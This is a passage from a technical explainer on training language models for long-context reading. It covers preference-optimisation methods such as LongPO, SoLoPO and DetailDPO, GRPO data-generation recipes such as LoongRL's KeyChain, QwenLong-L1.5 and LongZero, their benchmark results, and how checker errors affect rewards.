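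Nobody checks the answers in this procedure, and shared names are a rough guide to relevance. If the note about the warehouse doesn't mention any name or date from the question about underlying profit, the model would write the "good" answer without it and arrive at 28 percent.

Training on three responses to a long context takes a lot of memory. Tang and colleagues reduced this by basing their loss on SimPO, a variant of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. They also used short inputs to simulate long ones. A model tracks word order by numbering the tokens, and they left gaps in the numbering between chunks so that about 8,000 tokens could simulate a text of 64,000. Training took 16 hours on eight GPUs. The average score of a Llama-3-8B model with an 80,000-token window rose from 42.3 to 47.0 on LongBench, the long-document benchmark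 that preceded LongBench v2. Fine-tuning the same model on long instructions reached 42.8, but it used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference pairs.

*LongPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search for relevant chunks by picking an excerpt before the question is written. It takes a random excerpt of up to 32,000 tokens from a document of at least 64,000 and has the model write a question about the excerpt. The model then answers the question twice, once from the excerpt and once from the full document. LongPO treats the excerpt-based answer as chosen and the other as rejected.

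This method needs no human labels or stronger model, and the rejected answers contain the model's own mistakes on long texts. The first round trained Mistral-7B, which has a 32,000-token window, on 45,000 examples of up to 128,000 tokens. The trained model produced the examples for the second round, at 256,000 tokens, and the model from that round was then trained at 512,000.

### The reference model's weakness on long inputs

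When a developer uses DPO to teach a model to read 128,000 tokens, the reference model can't yet read inputs that long, so its probabilities for the answers don't mean much. Length alone can cause this problem. In *LongVPO*, a study of long videos, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) placed a short clip among blank frames and asked a model about the clip. The model did worse than when it saw the clip alone, especially when the clip was near the middle, even though the blank frames contained nothing it could mistake for the clip.

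LongPO gives the reference model the excerpt instead. Let x_long be the question with the full document and x_short the question with the excerpt. The implicit reward becomes

β log[π(y|x_long) / π_ref(y|x_short)]

The derivation is the same as for ordinary DPO, except that the KL penalty compares the policy's answers to the long input with the reference model's answers to the short one. The term with Z still cancels, because both responses in a pair share the same two inputs.

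Suppose that, given the excerpt, the model assigns the chosen response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −50. Given the full document, it assigns them −45 and −25, making the rejected response more likely. Ordinary DPO starts every pair at a weight of 0.5. In LongPO, this pair's log-ratios start at −25 and +25, so with β at 0.1 the margin is −5 and the weight is 0.99. If training brings the policy's log-probabilities given the full document to −20 and −50, matching those for the excerpt, the weight falls to 0.007 in ordinary DPO but only to 0.5 in LongPO. LongPO therefore gives the most weight to questions where the full document changes which response is more likely, and their weight stays high for longer than in ordinary DPO.

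Chen and colleagues describe the new reference as a constraint that keeps the policy close to its short-context behaviour. But the reference model's probabilities are constants in the loss, so they can change only the weight of each pair's update, not its direction. It isn't obvious why reweighting pairs should protect short-context ability, so the explanation may be incomplete.

The measured effect was still large. The team compared LongPO with ordinary DPO on the same pairs, using RULER and ∞Bench, which tests question answering and summarization on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. The RULER averages leave out its word-counting tasks.

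| Training of Mistral-7B | ∞Bench | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.8 | 66.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses | 30.0 | 73.2 |
| Ordinary DPO | 25.6 | 65.6 |
| LongPO, 128,000 tokens | 39.3 | 86.1 |
| LongPO, 512,000 tokens | 41.2 | 86.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning and ordinary DPO lowered the model's scores on most short-context tests by 10 to 20 points. LongPO caused almost no loss, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 59.2 to 60.0. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was trained with LongPO, its MMLU score fell slightly, from 74.3 to 73.6.

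Some of LongPO's gain probably comes from further training on long text rather than from the preference pairs. Its loss also includes ordinary next-token prediction over the document, the question and the chosen answer, and long-context scores were much lower without this term.

The gain also came mostly at the longest lengths. Qwen's average score across all the RULER tasks hardly changed up to 32,000 tokens, but it rose from 69.0 to 82.7 at 64,000 and from 24.5 to 75.4 at 128,000. LongPO seems to have extended the length of text the model can handle more than it improved its reading of texts it could already handle.

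### Learning preferences on short inputs only

In LongPO, the policy still has to read the full document for both responses. *SoLoPO* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead teaches the model which answer is better using only the short input. A second term in the loss trains the model to give an answer the same score with the short input as with the long one.

Their justification is an upper bound on the long-input loss. Let r(x, y) be the score of response y given input x. The preference loss L(x) is the average of f(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where f is a convex function, which for DPO is −log σ. Leaving out a margin parameter that DPO doesn't use, the theorem is

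L(x_long) ≤ ⅓ × [ L₃(x_short) + average of s(3 × |r(x_short, y) − r(x_long, y)|) ]

L₃ is the same loss with the gap between the two scores multiplied by 3, and s is any function that satisfies f(z) + f(−z) ≤ s(|z|). In words, the preference loss on long inputs is at most one third of the sum of a short-input loss and a penalty for disagreement between short-input and long-input scores.

The threes come from splitting the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores on the long input into three steps. The first step goes from the chosen response's score on the long input to its score on the short one, the second to the rejected response's score on the short input, and the third to the rejected response's score on the long input. The gap is the sum of these steps, which equals their average after each is multiplied by 3. Because the loss is convex, its value at an average is never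 larger than the average of its values, so the loss for the whole gap is at most the average of the losses for the three multiplied steps.

The theorem also needs an assumption, that irrelevant text makes the right preference harder to see:

p(y_c preferred to y_r | x_long) ≤ p(y_c preferred to y_r | x_short)

The two sides are equal if the inputs are identical. The assumption is reasonable when the extra text really is irrelevant.

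The bound is loose for DPO. Even if the scores agree perfectly, s can't be smaller than 2 ln 2, so the right-hand side never falls below 0.46, compared with a loss of 0.69 before training. But the method doesn't really need the theorem, because if each response gets the same score with the long input as with the short one, the gap between the two responses' scores is also the same, and so is the loss.

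In practice Sun and colleagues align the scores of the chosen response only. For DPO, the added term is proportional to

|β log π(y_c|x_short) − β log π(y_c|x_long)|

A rejected response may be something like "No answer", and there is little point in teaching the model to score that consistently. Leaving the rejected response out of the alignment also saves one reading of the long document. The theorem no longer applies, because nothing constrains the rejected response's score on the long input, but this variant did better than aligning both responses.

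Sun and colleagues leave the reference model out of the added term because its probabilities are constants during training. But a constant inside an absolute value changes where the minimum lies. If they had kept the reference model, all the log-ratios would be zero at the start, and the term would train the policy to keep whatever difference between short and long inputs the reference model already had. Without the reference model, the term trains the policy to make the good answer as probable with the full document as with the excerpt, which is the behaviour they want. It also means the reference model never has to process a long input.

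The training data came from MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require facts from several passages. The short input held the relevant passages and averaged 1,100 tokens. The long input also included unrelated passages and averaged 7,500. The team sampled 32 answers for each short input and used the known answer to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, a step LongPO does not include. This produced 5,000 training examples.

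The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B on question answering from LongBench and RULER, on LongBench v2, and on a set of short-context tests.

| Training | LongBench | RULER | LongBench v2 | Short tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.4 | 44.0 | 29.3 | 48.6 |
| DPO on short inputs | 43.2 | 56.6 | 25.5 | 49.0 |
| DPO on long inputs | 46.9 | 62.2 | 29.7 | 49.0 |
| LongPO, rerun on the MuSiQue data | 43.7 | 52.2 | 29.6 | 48.1 |
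| SoLoPO with DPO | 47.8 | 62.8 | 35.2 | 48.1 |

DPO on short inputs produced about two thirds of SoLoPO's gain on LongBench, so much of what the model learned for that benchmark was how to answer the kind of question it contains. The gain from short-input DPO didn't carry over to the longer and more varied texts of LongBench v2, where the score fell. SoLoPO's advantage is clearest on LongBench v2. It raised the score on inputs of more than 128,000 words from 26.1 to 35.0, although it used training inputs of no more than about 8,000 tokens. On LongBench and RULER, its lead over ordinary long-input DPO is less than a point. Sun and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint by its LongBench score, which probably makes all the trained models' scores on that benchmark slightly too high.

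Ordinary DPO on long inputs did not harm short-context ability here, whereas it caused heavy losses with LongPO's data. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues extended Mistral to four times its original context window, while Sun and colleagues stayed well within Qwen's. A weak reference model may matter mainly when training goes beyond the lengths the model can already handle.

SoLoPO also works with SimPO and ORPO, another variant that has no reference model. On LongBench, it beat training on long inputs by 3.8 points with SimPO and 4.2 with ORPO. The paper's text gives 10.9 points for ORPO, but that is the lead over ORPO trained on short inputs. The LongBench scores for both ORPO baselines are also identical to those for supervised fine-tuning, which may be a copying error.

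Ordinary DPO processes the long input twice per pair, while SoLoPO processes it once and the short input twice. With documents of 9,000 tokens, this cut the run time by 52 percent for DPO and 26 percent for ORPO. The reduction is larger for DPO because its reference model now processes only short inputs. With the same hardware and settings, the longest input that fitted in memory rose from 9,000 to 19,000 tokens.

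### Changing a single detail

Another way to know in advance which answer in a pair is better is to take a correct answer and introduce an error. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) did this for safety and environmental regulations with DetailDPO, the method in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*. DetailDPO changes exactly one detail in the correct answer: a number, a unit, the range of cases a rule covers, the rule's force ("shall" becomes "should") or a condition. To change a number, it multiplies the true value by a factor between 0.8 and 0.9 or between 1.1 and 1.2.

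The two answers are identical up to the changed detail, so the updates from the tokens before it cancel exactly. The tokens after it are also the same, but they follow slightly different text, so their updates cancel only approximately. The gradient at the changed tokens was on average 3.8 times as large as elsewhere, compared with 1.1 times for ordinary pairs.

Qwen2.5-7B got 28 percent of such details wrong before training, 15 percent after ordinary DPO and 11 percent after DetailDPO. Errors were more common on longer inputs both before and after training. DetailDPO lowered the error rate from 22 to 8 percent on inputs of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, and from 36 to 15 percent on inputs of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that DetailDPO's advantage over generic preference training grows with length, but their results by length compare it only with the untrained model. In that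 comparison, the relative reduction in errors shrinks slightly with length, from 64 to 58 percent.

The method is better at teaching a model to copy details accurately than to find them in the document. If the correct answer gives underlying profit for 2023 as 90 million, the rejected one might give it as 99 million. A model that misses the note about the warehouse would write 96 million. Training on this pair teaches the model to avoid 99 million but does little to teach it to look for the note. The altered details may also follow a pattern that a model can recognise without reading the document.

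### When the excerpt leaves something out

LongPO and SoLoPO both assume that the short input contains everything the answer needs. LongPO tries to ensure this by having the model write the question from the excerpt, but text outside the excerpt can still change the answer. Suppose the excerpt is the company's 2021 report and the question is how much profit the company made that year. From the excerpt, the model answers 80 million. Given all three reports, it may find the correction in the 2022 notes and answer 75 million. LongPO would mark 80 million as chosen and 75 million as rejected, training the model to ignore the correction. SoLoPO's assumption also fails here, because the longer input makes the right preference easier to see.

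LongPO adds to the risk by prompting the model for questions that connect ideas "across the entire document" while showing it only an excerpt. A question about the main theme of a book may have one answer based on chapter three and a better one based on the whole book. Sun and colleagues criticize LongPO more generally for never checking whether the chosen answer is better than the rejected one.

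SoLoPO's data avoid the problem because the team added unrelated passages to a set that was already complete. In a real report or contract, somebody first has to find all the relevant passages. Huang and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they joined short clips into long videos and wrote questions about one of the clips. They replaced other clips that looked too similar, or discarded the example, and could also use a language model to reject questions that another clip might answer. A similar filter for text could remove questions if other parts of the document are also relevant to them, but it would probably have to be good at recognising a correction in a distant footnote.

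Some tasks have no useful excerpt. Sun and colleagues describe tasks by the share of the input that is relevant. This share is well below 100 percent for most question answering, but it is 100 percent for translation because every sentence has to be translated. The short and long inputs are then the same, so the agreement term is zero and the method is essentially ordinary DPO. The efficiency gain also disappears, and unless the developer removes the redundant term, the policy processes the full text three times per pair instead of twice.

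The full RULER results for LongPO allow a rough test of this limit, because RULER includes both retrieval tasks, which depend on a few planted facts, and word-counting tasks, which depend on the whole text. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores before and after training.

| Input length in tokens | Retrieval, before | Retrieval, after | Counting, before | Counting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
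| 64,000 | 74.6 | 94.8 | 62.5 | 66.3 |
| 128,000 | 26.9 | 88.2 | 28.2 | 49.8 |

At 64,000 tokens, retrieval improved by 20 points and counting by 4. Both improved a good deal at 128,000 tokens, but only retrieval came close to its score at shorter lengths. Mistral's counting score at 128,000 tokens fell slightly, from 46.8 to 44.5, when Chen and colleagues trained the model further on longer documents.

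Summaries also depend on the whole text, but they improved. LongPO raised Qwen's summarisation score on ∞Bench from 22.9 to 32.1, and LOGO raised Llama's on LongBench from 22.2 to 28.1. Perhaps learning to handle the length at all also helps a model write better summaries, or perhaps a summary can score well even if it misses parts of the text, which would hurt a word count more.

The second stage of LongVPO builds pairs for questions that need several parts of the input. The model first writes a caption for each scene of a real long video. A language model then uses the captions to write a question and lists the scenes the answer depends on. According to the paper's text, the chosen answer comes from the full video, but the paper's diagram shows it coming from the relevant scenes. The rejected answer comes from only some of the relevant scenes, or from irrelevant ones. This differs from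 LongPO, where the rejected answer comes from too much text.

For the company reports, this recipe would pair a chosen answer of 20 percent, based on all four passages, with a rejected answer of 28 percent, based on the three passages other than the warehouse note. The rejected answer contains the mistake the model needs to unlearn. But whoever builds the pair must already know that there are four passages. LongVPO gets the equivalent information from captions, so it misses anything they omit.

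## How is GRPO used to train models on long documents?

To train a policy on long documents with GRPO, a team needs questions that have known answers and that the policy can't answer without reading the document.

Such questions are easiest to find in existing datasets. Wan and colleagues trained QwenLong-L1 on the 600 DocMath problems and 400 questions from two datasets that require combining facts from several passages. DeepSeek-R1 generated the other 600 or so, which were multiple-choice questions about legal, financial, insurance and production documents. But most existing datasets have fairly short texts, so later teams lengthened the texts or generated new questions.

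### Hiding the question in the document

In *LoongRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with 277,000 questions from three public collections, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. People had already settled on the answers, so no model had to supply them. The team kept 72,000 questions of medium difficulty and lengthened the text for each to about 16,000 tokens by adding passages from other questions. It then hid some of the questions using a method called KeyChain.

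In KeyChain, a program generates identifiers of 32 random characters and scatters pairs of them through the text. The first identifier in a pair points to the second, which starts another pair elsewhere, so the pairs form chains. The last identifier in each chain points to a question. One chain leads to the real question, and several others lead to questions that belong to different texts. The model receives the first identifier of the right chain in its prompt and has to find the question and answer it.

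In the company reports example, the prompt might give the identifier 7F3A (shortened here). A line in the 2022 report links 7F3A to C09E, and a line in the 2021 report links C09E to the question about underlying profit. The question is now hidden in the reports, but its correct answer is still 20 percent. Another chain starts at B512 and ends in a question about the number of employees. A model that follows this chain instead gets a reward of 0, even if it gives the correct number of employees.

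Real users don't hide questions like this, but Wang and colleagues argue that the exercise teaches the model to plan, retrieve what it needs, reason about it and recheck it. They support this mainly with sample responses, but they also ran a more informative test, replacing the KeyChain questions with the same number of ordinary ones. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 48.9 on five sets of questions from LongBench. It reached 66.2 after training on ordinary questions and 72.4 after training on KeyChain, so about three quarters of the gain didn't depend on the chains.

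The remaining quarter doesn't seem to come only from practice with familiar material. Two of the five test sets, NarrativeQA (stories) and Qasper (research papers), come from collections the team didn't train on. KeyChain raised scores on these two by 5.4 and 9.1 points compared with ordinary questions, on average at least as much as on the other three.

### Composing questions from graphs and tables

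KeyChain can only disguise existing questions. *QwenLong-L1.5* describes how Alibaba's team composed new ones from its documents, partly with a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts that each link two things. A language model might extract from one document that the company sold its warehouse to Harlow Freight, and from another that Harlow Freight has its headquarters in Rotterdam. A program merges the facts from many documents into the graph and follows a path through it, choosing facts that are far apart. The path becomes a question, such as "In which city is the buyer of the warehouse based?", and the end of the path is the answer. The team also made some names and dates vaguer so that the policy couldn't find the right passage by matching words.

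For numerical questions, the team selected documents with statistical tables and merged the contents into one large table. A language model wrote questions about this table and translated them into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Running each query produced the answer. The policy received only the original documents, joined into one long input, and not the merged table.

This makes the arithmetic reliable, but the answer can still be wrong if the table is. Suppose the question is "By how many millions did underlying profit rise between 2021 and 2023?" The correct answer is 15, but if the model that builds the table copies the two headline profits and leaves out the notes, the query returns 96 − 80, or 16. GRPO would then reward the policy for overlooking the correction and the warehouse.

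Some questions, such as those about an author's viewpoint, don't fit a graph or a table. For these, one model proposed a question and an answer, another tried to answer the question from the documents, and a third compared the two answers. If the answers matched, the team kept the question and showed it to the proposer in the next round with instructions to write a harder one. This check catches careless mistakes, but both models can still miss the same information in the documents and agree on a wrong answer.

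### Writing questions about real documents

When an input consists of many short documents and the question concerns only a few, the model may learn to exploit document boundaries or differences in formatting. Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) therefore preferred texts that were originally long for *GoLongRL*, such as books, research papers, court filings and financial reports. Of the dataset's 22,965 examples, about 14,000 come from existing collections and about 9,000 are new, although some 4,000 of the new ones only require the model to find a fact planted in a long text.

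Most of the other new examples are multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote them for documents that fit in its context window, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them for longer ones. Gemini then reread each document to check that it supported the chosen answer and ruled out the alternatives. The correctness of the answers therefore depends on how well Gemini reads long documents.

Lv and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because a program can check the answer by comparing letters. But with four options, a policy that guesses will be right a quarter of the time. In a group of eight rollouts, an average of two will be correct by chance, and GRPO reinforces the reasoning in those rollouts.

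The dataset covers nine kinds of task so that the policy isn't trained on retrieval alone, and each kind has its own scoring rule. However, four kinds supply more than 90 percent of the examples, and only 120 examples are summaries.

### Writing the answer before the document

Wan and Chen (2026) point out in *LONGZERO* that a model that can't yet read long texts reliably also can't reliably write or check questions about them for its own training. Their method, LongZero, therefore has the model write the questions and answers before the long text. The model being trained first writes a short description of a fictional world, with people, organisations, facts, questions and answers. The description also includes misleading facts, and must contain at least two people with the same surname and two organisations with similar names.

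The model then plans eight documents and decides which facts go into each, putting the facts needed to answer any one question in different documents. It writes the documents one at a time, and a program shuffles them. The program keeps a question only if its answer, or an accepted variant, appears word for word in the finished text.

The answer is fixed before any long text exists, so errors can enter only when the model expands the facts into documents. The final check catches a missing answer, but not a missing intermediate fact or a contradiction between two documents. Wan and Chen found such contradictions among the questions the model never solved. The method also works only for answers that the documents state outright. It couldn't produce the question about the company's underlying profit, because "20 percent" doesn't appear in the reports.

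A third of LongZero's training examples are retrieval tasks in the style of MRCR. The model writes all the poems and other near-identical items itself, and a program arranges them in a long conversation. Because the program chooses their order, the correct answer is certain.

### Choosing questions worth training on

Even a question with a correct answer is useless for training if the policy can answer it without reading the documents. If the company in the example were famous, the policy might remember its profits and never consult the reports. *QwenLong-L1.5* therefore asked a model each question without the documents and discarded those it answered correctly. LongZero mostly avoids this problem because the people in its worlds are fictional.

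The Alibaba team also added irrelevant documents and tested the questions again, dropping a question as too fragile if several attempts all failed. This removes questions that become ambiguous, such as one about "the company" when the input includes the filings of three companies. It also removes sound questions that are too hard at the new length. That seems a pity, since long-context training is meant to help with these questions, although GRPO couldn't have used them yet. These checks and filters for difficulty, duplicates and overlap with the test sets reduced 42,700 questions to 14,100.

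To avoid wasted groups, most teams also have a model attempt each question several times before training and keep the questions it answers correctly only some of the time. Which questions remain depends on the model and the number of attempts. Wang and colleagues used eight attempts by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before they lengthened the texts or added any chains, so their filter measured the difficulty of the original question rather than its difficulty in a long document.

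In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested each question with its long input, but gave the model only four attempts and discarded the question if all four failed. A question that the model answers correctly 10 percent of the time has a 66 percent chance of being discarded, even though a group of eight rollouts would have a 57 percent chance of containing at least one success. The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The team then trained that model and two smaller ones on the remaining questions, some of which were presumably still too hard for the smaller models.

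In LongZero, the model being trained filters the questions, so their difficulty matches its ability. This filtering discards most questions, because Qwen3-4B-Thinking always solved 69 percent of the ones it wrote and never solved 13 percent. To obtain 2,560 usable questions, it had to write about 14,400 and generate about 55,000 answers.

Any such filter also goes out of date as the policy improves. Wang and colleagues filtered their examples again partway through training and continued with the 30 to 40 percent that the policy still got wrong at least once.

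Lv and colleagues used low success rates to look for wrong answers in the data. They gave each generated question to a 4-billion-parameter model and passed the harder ones to a 30-billion-parameter model. If the larger model succeeded less than a quarter of the time, they assumed the recorded answer was probably wrong and dropped the question. But a difficult question with a correct answer can also have a low success rate. If seven of eight attempts miss the warehouse and answer 28 percent, the filter drops a question that would teach the policy to look for the note. The team also kept many easy questions. The 4-billion-parameter model always solved about 31 percent of the final dataset and never solved 11 percent, so it would have learned nothing from roughly two fifths of the examples at the start of training.

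### Results of the main recipes

The table shows each model's average score before and after training. The averages come from different sets of tests, so scores generally aren't comparable across rows.

| Trained model | Starting model | Training examples | Longest input in the data (tokens) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwenLong-L1-32B, with GRPO | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1,591 | 59,559 | 65.6 | 70.3 |
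| LoongRL-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21,024 | 20,670 | 48.9 | 72.4 |
| LoongRL-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 21,024 | 20,670 | 53.1 | 74.2 |
| QwenLong-L1.5 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 14,100 | 119,932 | 61.9 | 71.8 |
| GoLongRL-30B-A3B, with GRPO | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 22,965 | about 256,000 | 60.1 | 69.8 |
| LongZero | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 3,456 | under 33,000 | 54.7 | 57.4 |

Some of these gains came from fine-tuning before GRPO. Wan and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on 5,305 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which alone raised the average from 65.6 to 68.7, about two thirds of the total improvement. With a 14-billion-parameter model, most of the improvement came from GRPO, which added 3.2 points after fine-tuning had added 0.8.

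QwenLong-L1.5's 9.9-point gain also has more than one source. Plain GRPO raised the score to 67.2, and the rest of the gain came with changes to the training procedure, including lengthening the inputs in stages and using techniques to keep training stable.

LoongRL's gains are by far the largest, but it started from different models. Qwen2.5-Instruct models don't usually reason at length before they answer, whereas the other starting models do, so some of the gain probably comes from learning to reason at length. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate long reasoning, scored 64.9 on the same tests without LoongRL's training, 11.8 points above Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. However, the 7-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill-Qwen scored only 31.2, so reasoning at length doesn't automatically help.

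### Training on shorter inputs than the test

Generating and processing rollouts takes much less compute at 16,000 tokens than at 128,000, so training is more practical if a model can learn on shorter inputs and apply the skill to longer ones. LoongRL-7B improved on RULER by 1.1 points at 16,000 tokens and by 7.4 points at 128,000, from 69.4 to 76.8. The 14-billion-parameter model improved by 6.3 points at 128,000 tokens.

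Both starting models already had a context window of 128,000 tokens, so the training didn't have to extend it. The data also included 1,024 retrieval examples modelled on RULER, so the RULER result is good evidence that practice at finding planted facts carries over to longer texts, but weaker evidence that reasoning does. NarrativeQA is a better test of reasoning. On its stories of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, LoongRL-7B's score rose from 42.4 to 57.2, so reasoning seems to carry over to texts two to four times as long as those in training.

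Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens and tested it on LongBench v2. Its score rose by 8.6 points on inputs within the training length, 6.9 points on inputs of 64,000 to 256,000 tokens, and 2.1 points on inputs above 512,000. But the model received at most 230,000 tokens of each input, so the 2.1-point gain can't show that it learned to read half a million tokens.

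### Different datasets in the same setup

These teams used different starting models, training settings and tests, so it is hard to tell whose data are best. Xu and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison by training the same three models with the same GRPO setup on different datasets. These included DocQA-RL-1.6K (the 1,591 questions from QwenLong-L1) and KeyChain-15K (the public data from LoongRL, with about 15,000 examples of 16,000 tokens each).

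The third was their own mixture of eight datasets, with 14,069 examples. In some, the model must find a planted fact that shares no keywords with the question. For example, the question might be who enjoys eating fish, and the planted fact that Alice loves the texture of salmon. In others, the model must compare several people or trace a chain of relationships through web pages. The mixture also includes 654 questions in the KeyChain format and 2,562 difficult maths problems. A language model rewrote the maths problems as stories, and a program scattered pieces of them through unrelated text.

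The table gives the average over seven long-context benchmarks.

| Training data | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.42 | 49.93 | 61.82 |
| DocQA-RL-1.6K | 55.08 | 49.08 | 64.02 |
| KeyChain-15K | 57.97 | 52.08 | 64.57 |
| Mixture of eight datasets | 60.63 | 53.10 | 68.23 |

The mixture did best with every model, while training on DocQA-RL-1.6K made Qwen3-8B slightly worse. It lost 3.4 points on FRAMES and 3.0 on GraphWalks, which involves tracing links through a large network, and gained about a point on each of the two LongBench tests. The overall loss of 0.85 points is small enough that another training run might reverse it. Still, a long-document dataset with correct answers evidently doesn't guarantee an improvement.

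Dataset size may explain part of the difference. Qwen3-8B trained for 100 steps of 128 questions, or 12,800 in total. If every dataset had the same number of steps, the model went through DocQA-RL-1.6K about eight times but didn't quite finish either of the other two. By the later passes, it had probably learned to answer many of the 1,591 questions every time. A developer can therefore use the comparison to choose a dataset, but not to judge whether the questions in the smaller one are worse.

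Xu and colleagues attribute the mixture's success to its combination of three skills: retrieving facts, combining evidence and reasoning. They tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Thinking on parts of the mixture for 50 steps. Retrieval data alone raised the average from 53.4 to 55.8, evidence-combining data to 56.4 and maths problems to 56.9. All three together reached 57.6, but retrieval data and maths problems reached 57.5 without the third kind. Adding evidence-combining data to the maths problems lowered the score to 56.0. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show that a model needs all three kinds of data. The more striking result is that the maths problems, which were buried in irrelevant text, produced more than four fifths of the gain on their own.

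The same team also continued training AgentCPM-Explore, a small model that searches the web, with the mixture. Given three attempts per question, the model solved 70.9 percent of GAIA, a test for general assistants, up from 66.1 percent. On a sample from BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, it solved 34 percent, up from 27 percent. These gains are encouraging but amount to only six more questions out of 127 on GAIA and seven more out of 100 on BrowseComp.

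### Tests that resemble the training data

QwenLong-L1.5 improved by an average of 9.9 points across six tests, but more than half of that came from a 31.7-point gain on MRCR. Without MRCR, the average gain is 5.5 points. The training data included tasks that, like MRCR, ask the model to retrieve something from a long dialogue. The method of generating questions from tables is similarly connected to CorpusQA, another of the six tests, because the team modelled it on their group's earlier work, which also introduced CorpusQA. Without either test, the average gain is 4.5 points, which is still worthwhile, and scores rose on all four remaining tests.

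The problem is more serious in *GoLongRL*, which used benchmark scores to decide what data to add. The second version of its dataset raised the MRCR score only to 40.7, so the third version added examples aimed at the weak skills and raised the score to 67.5. *GoLongRL* removed any training question that shared 13 consecutive words or word pieces with a test question. This prevents copying, but the training tasks can still have the same form as the test.

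Lv and colleagues conclude that their data are better than those of *QwenLong-L1.5* because, with plain GRPO, models trained on their data scored 6.1 points higher at 4 billion parameters and 2.6 points higher at 30 billion. Without the MRCR benchmark, these leads shrink to 2.0 and 0.1 points. The comparison also relies on the Alibaba team's published scores, although the two teams report different MRCR scores, 51.3 and 41.6, for the same 30-billion-parameter model before training.

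LongZero trains on the MRCR format but doesn't include it among its five tests, so its results give a rough check on whether skill at MRCR carries over to other tasks. Training on retrieval tasks alone lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average score slightly, from 54.7 to 53.9. Training on reasoning questions alone raised it to 55.4, and a mixture of two reasoning questions for every retrieval task raised it to 57.4. Retrieval practice seems useful as a supplement, but a large gain on MRCR is weak evidence of how well a model will answer a question about three annual reports.

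Wan and Chen also trained the small model on questions that a 397-billion-parameter model wrote about real documents. It scored 56.0, compared with 57.4 when LongZero trained it on questions it wrote itself. Wan and Chen suggest that self-written questions better suit the policy's ability. That may be so, but the gap is only 1.4 points, and they had filtered the large model's questions to match the policy. With Qwen3-8B, LongZero gained just one point over the starting model.

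Some gains don't seem to depend on the choice of training data. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Thinking improved by seven to nine points on DocFinQA, a test of questions about financial reports, whichever of the three datasets it was trained on, including the one with only buried maths problems. Perhaps training taught the model to finish its reasoning in time or to state its answer in a form that the grader accepts. Comparing the trained model with the untrained one doesn't show whether the gain came from such habits or from better reading.

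All the starting models in these experiments belong to Alibaba's Qwen family or derive from it, and none has more than 32 billion parameters. *QwenLong-L1.5* reports an average close to those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which have since been superseded. Lv and colleagues also tested Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the same six benchmarks. Without additional training, it averaged 74.9, compared with 71.8 for QwenLong-L1.5 and 69.8 for their own model. At 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 scored 68.8 and GoLongRL 62.2.

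Qwen3.5's own training may have included similar data, so these scores don't mean that the recipes had no value. Lv and colleagues suggest applying their recipe to stronger starting models. But Qwen3.5-4B already scores 96 on MRCR, the test that contributed most to the earlier averages, so it can't gain another 27 or 32 points there.

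## Why do verifiable rewards matter, and how reliable are they for long documents?

In GRPO, the policy generates new answers throughout training, so the developer can't label the good ones in advance and needs a checker to score them. The update reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so any mistakes the checker makes affect the policy's later answers.

### What a wrong score does to training

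Reward errors do harm when they affect some rollouts in a group more than others. If a judge scores all eight answers in a group 0.2 too high, the average also rises by 0.2 and the advantages stay the same, so the error doesn't affect training.

On hard questions, a false accept (a wrong answer that passes) does more damage than a false reject (a right answer that fails). Suppose the question about underlying profit is so hard that all eight rollouts are wrong. A perfect checker gives each of them 0, and the policy learns nothing. If the checker accepts one by mistake, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the other seven get −0.38. The policy then learns a wrong answer. Now suppose one rollout is right and the checker rejects it. All the rewards are again 0, so the policy misses a chance to learn but doesn't learn anything false.

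False accepts also make up a larger share of the rewarded answers when questions are hard. Suppose 1 percent of the policy's answers are right, and the checker accepts all of these along with 5 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones, so only about one accepted answer in six is right. If half the policy's answers were right, about 95 percent of the accepted answers would be right. Longer documents usually lower the success rate, so a checker that works well at 8,000 tokens may mostly reward wrong answers at 128,000.

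This is less disastrous than it sounds if the errors are random. Each wrong answer has a 5 percent chance of a reward and each right answer has a 100 percent chance, so over many groups training still favours right answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe this with a single number:

J = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate

J, the difference between a right answer's chance of a reward and a wrong answer's, is 0.95 in the example. If the errors are random and GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the average update is J times the update from a perfect checker. Learning slows as J falls, stops when J reaches 0 and reverses when J is negative. Errors that always favour the same wrong answer don't average out. If the checker consistently accepts the wrong answer "28 percent", training reinforces that answer every time the policy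 gives it.

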